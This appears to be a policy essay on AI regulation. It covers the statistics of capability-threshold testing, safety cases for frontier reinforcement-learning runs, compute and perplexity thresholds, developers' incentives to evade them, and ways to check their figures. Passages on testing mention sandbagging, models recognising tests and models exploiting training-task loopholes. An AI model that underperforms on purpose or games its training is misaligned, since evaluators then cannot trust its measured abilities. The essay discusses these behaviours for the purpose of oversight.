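The highest score from several checkpoints tends to overstate a model's ability. Suppose a test has 150 tasks and every checkpoint has a 45% chance of solving each one. Each checkpoint's score then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the highest of ten scores averages about 51%. A developer that looked only at the highest score would conclude that the model had passed 50%, although every checkpoint's true success rate was 45%.

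Counting a positive result only when an immediate second test confirms it reduces the risk of a false positive at each checkpoint from 5% to 0.25%, if the two tests' errors are independent.

| Checkpoints tested | False crossing if one positive counts | False crossing if a second test must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 4.9% |

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because successive checkpoints resemble each other. If one checkpoint solves a flawed task by a shortcut, the next probably will too. This makes the 40% too high, but it also makes confirmation less useful, since repeating a test may repeat its mistake. A second test should therefore use new tasks or a different method. OpenAI did this with Astra when it moved from ExploitBench to newly disclosed flaws and then to expert assessments.

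Confirmation also makes it easier to miss a real crossing. If a test detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present, two tests in a row detect it only 64% of the time. When a company tests many checkpoints, it can still detect a missed crossing later. If the invented model acquires the capability on day 29, the next test is on day 30. On average, single tests would detect the crossing about a day and a half after day 30, and confirmed tests about three and a half days after. A company that tests only the finished model would miss the capability 20% of the time with one test and 36% if it requires two positive tests.

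A test can miss a crossing for reasons other than statistical noise. With the original harness, a tester would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was far below 30% on the public games, and repeating the test would have made the tester more confident in that wrong conclusion. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging as an area that still needed better tests.

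A safety margin reduces the risk of missing a crossing by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. In the example with 150 tasks, suppose the dangerous level is 50% and the developer sets the alarm at 42%. A model at 50% would then escape detection in only about 2.5% of tests, but a model at 45%, which is below the dangerous level, would set off the alarm 77% of the time. That is acceptable if the alarm leads to a few weeks of closer testing and tighter security, but much less so if it stops the run.

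The margin also has to cover what the model might learn between two tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy combined a sixfold margin in effective compute with tests after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly passed one round should still have been short of the dangerous level at the next. This assumes that capability grows predictably with compute, which Anthropic could not be sure of for a skill that no model had yet shown.

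### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) relies less on detecting that a model has crossed a threshold. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition but refers to whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI wants to use safety cases earlier, while the system is still changing during training. An argument that holds for one checkpoint may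 fail for the next, so a training safety case has to cover the models the run could still produce as well as the current one.

The guidelines cover the training itself, the containment of the model and the monitoring of what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures:

- Developers check training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them.
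- They measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training has to stop.
- They use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the test environments and find gaps.
- They keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later.
- A live monitor alerts staff to dangerous actions and can pause the run automatically.

A safety case requires the developer to show that continuing is safe, so failing to detect a dangerous capability is no longer enough to justify continuing. If a test misses such a capability, the containment and monitoring in the safety case should still be in place. But this approach still relies on thresholds. The levels for test recognition are applied at each checkpoint, which raises the same problem of false crossings. Someone also has to define a "frontier" run, and the available definitions use compute or capability.

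The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to pre-training or to internal or external use. The invented developer would need its first safety case when it starts reinforcement learning, on day 60 at the earliest. By then the run would have been above 10^26 FLOP for a month. That timing may be reasonable for the risk OpenAI is addressing, since reinforcement learning is the stage at which models act with tools and can reach other systems, but it would not help protect early checkpoints from theft.

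OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be hard. It had introduced them as an internal process by November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The invented developer would need these reviews by day 75 and day 150, regardless of what the tests had found in between.

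At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that the industry agree on successive capability thresholds, and that a company be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity together with other tests. For the first threshold, they would judge the safeguards mainly by how reliably people can monitor the model.

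Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *p_N*, its perplexity is

(*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate perplexity for any checkpoint with little compute, and it usually falls smoothly during pre-training. It is therefore almost as easy to forecast as compute, and it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

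The main weakness of perplexity is that scores from different companies' models can't always be compared. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 100 tokens and its model gives each a probability of one eighth. Another company's software splits the same passage into 150 tokens, and its model gives each a probability of one quarter. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, 2^−300, but their perplexities are 8 and 4. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to test on the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had used for training.

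Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the values on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

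## How developers can respond to each definition, and how compliance can be checked

A company that knows the threshold can train a slightly smaller model, count its operations differently, or move the event that triggers a duty. Its choice depends on how much a larger model is worth, how much being covered by the rule would cost, and how likely an authority is to notice.

### When it pays to shrink a run

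Suppose tenfold more training compute makes a model worth $1 billion more to its developer, after the cost of the compute, and coverage by a law costs $20 million. Suppose also that value grows with the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Cutting a planned run of *C* FLOP down to a threshold of *T* FLOP then loses

$1 billion × log₁₀(*C* ÷ *T*).

The loss is less than $20 million if *C* ÷ *T* is below 10^0.02, or about 1.047. Shrinking the run therefore pays only if the planned run is less than about 5% above the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer that planned 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP would save $20 million and lose $17 million by cutting its run. One that planned 1.1 × 10^26 would lose $41 million, and the first invented developer, at 2.1 × 10^26, would lose $322 million.

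Few runs fall this close to a threshold. If 50 planned runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, only one would be in the 5% band. The band is narrower than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in compute estimates. A developer this close to a threshold may have one defensible estimate above it and another below, and it loses nothing by choosing the lower one.

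The width of the band depends on both dollar figures. The table shows how far above the threshold a planned run can be and still be worth shrinking.

| Cost of coverage | Tenfold compute worth $200 million | Worth $1 billion | Worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| $20 million | 26% | 5% | 0.9% |
| $100 million | 216% | 26% | 5% |

If tenfold compute is worth $1 billion, coverage has to cost about $114 million before the band is as wide as the Commission's margin.

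The assumption about the cost of compute matters even more. Suppose the $1 billion is the value before paying for compute, and the developer has chosen the size at which one more operation would add exactly as much value as it costs. A slightly smaller run is then almost as profitable. A developer that planned 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP would lose $130 million of value by stopping at 10^26 but save $113 million on compute. The net loss of $17 million is less than coverage would cost, and the band reaches about 38% above the threshold. This case requires compute to cost more than twice as much as it does at $2 per chip-hour, a price at which the band is about 7%. But the band could be closer to 38% for a company with other good uses for its chips, because the chip-hours it frees are worth more to it than their rental price.

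Two further assumptions may make the formula overestimate how much companies will shrink their models. First, shrinking a model slightly could hurt a company far more than the formula suggests if it lets a rival take the lead. Second, the formula treats coverage as a cost of each model, but the California and New York laws cover the company. Once a company has trained one frontier model, shrinking the next one spares it only the duties that apply to each model, such as publishing a transparency report.

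### French firms at 50 employees

French labour law shows how companies behave near a threshold. A firm with 50 employees has had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) reports a sharp drop in the number of manufacturing firms between 49 and 50 employees. In the paper's model, a manager compares the profit from staying at 49 with the profit from growing and paying for the extra duties, much as the developer above compares two sizes of run.

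They estimate that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. Because most of this cost grows with the number of workers, it also makes firms well above the threshold smaller than they would otherwise be. The duties of AI developers look more like a fixed cost, since a safety framework for a run of 10^27 FLOP need not cost ten times as much as one for 10^26. If so, the duties should not affect the size of runs far above the threshold.

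But many of the missing firms probably had 50 or more employees and declared fewer. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared the sizes employers declared on tax forms with sizes reconstructed from social security records. The peak at 49 employees appeared only in the declared figures. The legal headcount was complicated to calculate and hard to check, and employers faced practically no penalty for a false declaration. Whether a firm set up a works council or a profit-sharing scheme depended on its declared size rather than its reconstructed size.

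The newest French figures support the same conclusion. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, count 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50 in the tax filings for 2018, but find no marked clustering below 50 in the checked social security data. They do find slightly more firms than expected between 30 and 50 employees, and these firms grow a little more slowly. They find no sign that firms were splitting into subsidiaries or replacing workers with machines, interns or apprentices.

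Researchers still disagree about how much the threshold affects firms' actual size. Garicano and colleagues also tested their estimate on social security data and got similar results, because it depends mainly on there being fewer firms at all sizes above 50 and less on the spike at 49. Still, the French case suggests that when companies apply a threshold to themselves and nobody checks, they understate their headcount more often than they stay small. Developers could underreport compute in the same way, since the total is complicated and they calculate it themselves.

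Nobody could detect AI models bunching within 5%, or even 38%, of a compute threshold in the same way. Thousands of French firms have close to 50 employees, but only a few dozen models are near any compute threshold, and outside estimates of their compute can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

Since 2020, France has counted a firm as having crossed a workforce threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why the sizes firms declare have become more realistic. In 2016, tax filings showed 39 firms with 50 or 51 employees for every 100 with 48 or 49, and by 2022 there were 52 for every 100. A waiting period would do little for training compute, because a model's total never falls. It makes more sense for revenue or test scores, which can fall.

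### What a developer gains under each trigger

A developer can also change when a duty begins without changing the model. The opportunities depend on which event the rule uses.

| Trigger | What the developer can do | What an authority needs to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Approve the run in stages, or avoid recording a decision | What managers intended, from budgets, chip reservations and staff |
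| Start | Call the first weeks an experiment and continue from its checkpoint | When the job began and which later model used its weights |
| Crossing | Stop just short, or attribute operations to another model | The running total and the origin of each checkpoint |
| Completion | Keep training and call the model a preview | That staff already rely on it for real work |
| Release | Keep the model inside, or describe outside access as testing | Who has access and for what purpose |

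The first invented developer could approve 9 × 10^25 FLOP on day -14 and the rest on day 25, one day before the first budget runs out. Its records would then date the decision to cross 10^26 FLOP 39 days later than the real one. A contract that reserved all 100,000 chips for 60 days would be good evidence against the later date. Without such a document, the authority would depend on the testimony of someone who was present when the decision was made.

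Release is the easiest event to prove, since customers notice it, but developers also have the most freedom to choose its date. If a rule begins at release, the cost of coverage alone gives companies little reason to hold models back. At an interest rate of 10%, postponing a one-off cost of $20 million by a year saves about $2 million. Even if coverage cost $20 million every year, a company that sold $900 million of services in the five months after release, like the new company in the American example, would cover a year's cost with less than four days of sales.

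Companies have stronger reasons to keep a model internal than avoiding a release trigger. They may want to use it for their own research, hide its abilities from competitors or make it safer first. The trigger doesn't cause these delays, but it leaves the model uncovered until release. This gap is largest for models that are worth more to the company for doing research than as products.

Waiting also lets a developer evaluate the model before deciding whether to pay for coverage. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of producing a model worth releasing, and coverage costs $20 million. The developer pays an average of $6 million per run if coverage begins at release, and $20 million if it begins at commitment. Deciding later therefore saves an average of $14 million per run, which gives companies a good reason to lobby for late triggers even when they have nothing to hide.

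An authority also gains from waiting, because it can fit the safeguards to a tested model. But protection against theft must be in place before the tests, and a disappointing model may still be dangerous in someone else's hands. Heim and Koessler suggest a compromise in which compute determines the precautions at first, and the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. In the example, if half of the $20 million fell due after the tests and the duties ended for the 70% of runs that disappoint, the average cost would drop to $13 million.

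### Avoiding the count without losing the capability

Shrinking a run makes the model worse, so it pays only when the planned run is near the threshold. A method that lowers the count without reducing capability pays for a run of any size, as long as it costs less than coverage. With the figures above, a developer planning a run at ten times the threshold would accept such a method at $19 million, although it would never consider cutting the run by 90%.

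*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to get comparable capabilities from much less compute. How much each method lowers the official total depends on the counting rule. Distillation lowers it most, because both the European Commission and the experts who advised it leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Reusing a base model lowers the total only if the rule starts a new count for each version or each company.

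Post-training enhancements can also improve a model far more than their operation count suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. In the simple model, that gain is worth $700 million to $1.3 billion, and it often takes only about 1% more operations. A cumulative count includes those operations but doesn't measure how much they improved the model.

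Erben and colleagues consider this the more serious of two ways in which compute thresholds could fail. If companies stopped training larger base models and instead used little compute to improve old ones, a threshold would no longer identify the most advanced models, and lowering it would only add many harmless ones. In 2025 they saw no sign of this shift. Post-training has since become more important, but as long as it takes a lot of compute, a cumulative count will still reflect it.

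A developer can also raise a model's capability after training by letting it compute for longer on each task. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. The gains eventually level off unless researchers find better ways to use the extra computation. If a threshold included this computation, the total would depend on how each customer uses the model, so the developer could not calculate it in advance.

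Distributed training changes what outsiders can see but not the total compute. If the first invented developer spread its 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over three cloud companies, each would see 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would legally have crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but none of the three companies would have had reason to report it. Such training is difficult because computers in different places have to constantly exchange their changes to the parameters.

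Companies adopt all these methods to save money or electricity, so using them doesn't prove that a company wanted to avoid a law. An authority that had to prove this motive would usually fail, so a counting rule that doesn't depend on motive would work better.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. A threshold that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture between 14 and 16 new models each year, according to the median forecast. A regulator with a fixed number of staff could plan for this more stable number much more easily.

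A moving threshold lets companies influence who is covered. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, which is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and one company has secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^27. That model is above the threshold whether or not the company discloses it. Disclosure would raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so models between those two values, both the company's own and its rivals', would no longer be covered. A company with many mid-sized models therefore gains from disclosure, but one whose only important model is its largest gains from secrecy, because its rivals remain covered.

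Erben and colleagues warn that developers might also disclose capabilities they never intend to deploy. This is easiest under a first-crossing definition of the largest run, which would count runs that were abandoned or only announced. If only released models count, a company has to release a model to raise the threshold, but a secret run can leave the threshold too low for months. A rule could limit both problems by using only totals that an authority has checked.

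Developers can also benefit from waiting, because the threshold rises with the largest run. If the largest run grows 4.5 times a year, a model 5% above the threshold falls below it after about 12 days, and one 30% above it after about two months. In practice the threshold would rise in jumps. Grok 4 remained the largest run for more than a year, so the threshold would not have changed during that time.

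Reviewing the threshold at fixed intervals has a similar weakness, because developers can schedule their runs around the reviews. If reviews were six months apart, the regulator would also have to allow in advance for compute to roughly double. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that can act at any time, and would have regulators publish the range within which they expect the threshold to move. They accept that this leaves developers less certain about their obligations.

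### Five ways to check a developer's figures

A developer has a financial incentive to report a false count if the expected penalty is smaller than the savings. Hiding a run saves the $20 million that coverage would cost, so if the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to make hiding it unprofitable. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that, although a company would also risk its reputation and its contracts. A European fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed that amount for a company with turnover above about $3.3 billion.

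The simplest check is to compare two estimates of a training run's compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. Smaller gaps prove little, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The first hypothetical developer could still pass this check if it reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10^26, since these differ by a factor of only 2.3. It could also falsify both estimates so that they agreed.

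Electricity use is harder to falsify, since the power company has its own records. If each of the 100,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, 60 days of training use about 200 gigawatt-hours. A run that stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 26 days and used about 87 gigawatt-hours. The developer could still claim that the chips spent the other 34 days serving customers, so an authority would have reason to ask questions but could not prove from the records alone how large the training run was.

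Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, in use for weeks, strongly suggest a large training run. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the run's compute, because some of the time may have gone to other work. This evidence is available during the run, and a reservation can point to a run that hasn't started. It is much less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as at Google. Another difficulty for Europe is that about three quarters of data centres are outside it. Erben and colleagues therefore mention a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud company for records to prove that they have complied.

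Governments can also keep a record of large computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is exactly the peak of the first invented developer's cluster. Regulators can find unreported clusters from chip sales, satellite images and energy use. The record helps them decide whom to ask by showing who could have trained a large model, but it can't show what each cluster was used for.

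Investigators can use test scores to check a developer's reported compute without access to its records. More compute generally produces better scores, so a model that does unusually well for its reported compute deserves a closer look. The method is only good for spot checks. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, a newer model can match one from 18 months earlier with a quarter of the compute. An investigator who ignored the dates would overestimate the newer model's compute fourfold, and distillation could mislead the investigator further. Investigators also need a model to test, so they usually have to wait for its release.

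Whistleblowers can provide evidence that the other methods can't. An engineer may know that managers planned to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP but recorded only half that, or that a supposed experiment became the first month of a real run. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches. This works only if someone is willing to speak and the rule is clear enough for employees to recognise a breach. A breach is harder to report if the test is "reasonably likely to exceed the threshold" than if it is a number in an approved budget.

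| Method | Intention to train | Unfinished run | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two estimates compared | No | Yes, if the developer hands over honest records | Yes, roughly |
| Cloud companies' records | A strong hint, from reservations | Yes, as an upper limit | Yes, if someone links the run to the model |
| Map of large clusters | A weak hint | Shows only that one is possible | No |
| Test scores | No | Only with access to a checkpoint | Roughly |
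| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Enforcing a rule that begins at commitment therefore depends mostly on documents and witnesses. An authority that can't demand documents or protect witnesses will rarely prove a breach before training starts. Erben and colleagues also describe chips that would log their own activity, which inspectors could in principle use to date a crossing to the hour. The technology was not available in 2025, and it would need the cooperation of chipmakers and governments around the world.

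### Can compute thresholds last?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case in a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where she then led a research group. It contrasts compute thresholds with those for measures such as low birth weight, which has a direct, well-documented link to harm. Compute has no such link to risk, which also depends on the data, the safeguards and how people use a model. A fixed compute threshold therefore burdens some harmless large models, misses some dangerous small ones and rewards companies for manipulating the compute count.

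Cohere's main evidence is that small models often beat larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data takes as much compute to train. Cohere also has an interest in the outcome because it develops AI models. But its main point has held up well. GPT-5, for example, outperforms the larger GPT-4.5.

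Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model if the law has another way to cover the ones it misses. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its capabilities. This works only if the Commission identifies dangerous models below the threshold in time, which requires the testing that the compute threshold was meant to make unnecessary. Erben and colleagues also concede that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis.

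Policy analyst Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047, that no fixed number can stay right for long. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold gradually covers startups as well as large companies. If legislators raise the threshold to spare startups, more efficient training soon allows models below the new line to match today's most advanced capabilities. Ball gives the example of 8-billion-parameter models that matched GPT-4 on key tests 18 months after its release. He also thought that SB 1047 would probably have missed OpenAI's first reasoning models, the kind of system it was supposed to regulate.

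Whether Ball's objection holds depends on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to examine new capabilities when they first appear, regulators can raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. Last year's capabilities will then fall below it, but someone will already have examined them. If the aim is to control every model with a given dangerous capability, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, and would soon cover hundreds of developers. Ball is right that no compute threshold will work for long for this second aim. He accepts one for the first aim, at least as a temporary way to identify the models that the largest companies will train over the next few years.

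It is less clear whether his worry about distributed training was justified. He feared that evaders would learn exactly how to split a run from rules requiring data centres to identify their large customers. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that such evasion is unlikely for the biggest models, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would have to lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive for a well-known company that keeps a run secret, but less so for one that reports its run and leaves out some of the operations, which is closer to what French employers did.

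Transformer's strongest argument for a compute threshold is that the alternatives work less well as a first filter. Dangerous capabilities are a better measure of risk than compute, but testing for them is expensive. Without a cheap filter, every developer would have to test every model, which only large companies could afford. A compute threshold limits the tests to the few companies that can easily pay for them. The number of users is a poor substitute because nobody knows it until after release.

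Critics can answer that a first filter need not count operations. California, New York and Illinois already use revenue alongside compute, and a test based on a company's total research spending would be harder to avoid by distilling or splitting a model. But a test based on revenue or spending identifies only the company, not which of its runs needs attention or when.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. How much the errors in these proxies matter depends on what the rule requires. If developers only have to register their models, a threshold that covers too many models creates some unnecessary paperwork, but the government learns much more about who is building what. For rules that stop a company from deploying a model, regulators need to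 weigh the benefits and drawbacks carefully and use criteria that can change over time.

This argument is convincing for registration, and it suggests why a first-crossing definition is easier to defend there than elsewhere. A company that mistakenly notifies early has only filled in an unnecessary form, whereas late notification can leave the authority without the weeks it needs to prepare its tests. But the European duties require much more than a form, and a developer has to meet them even while it argues that the threshold should not have covered its model.
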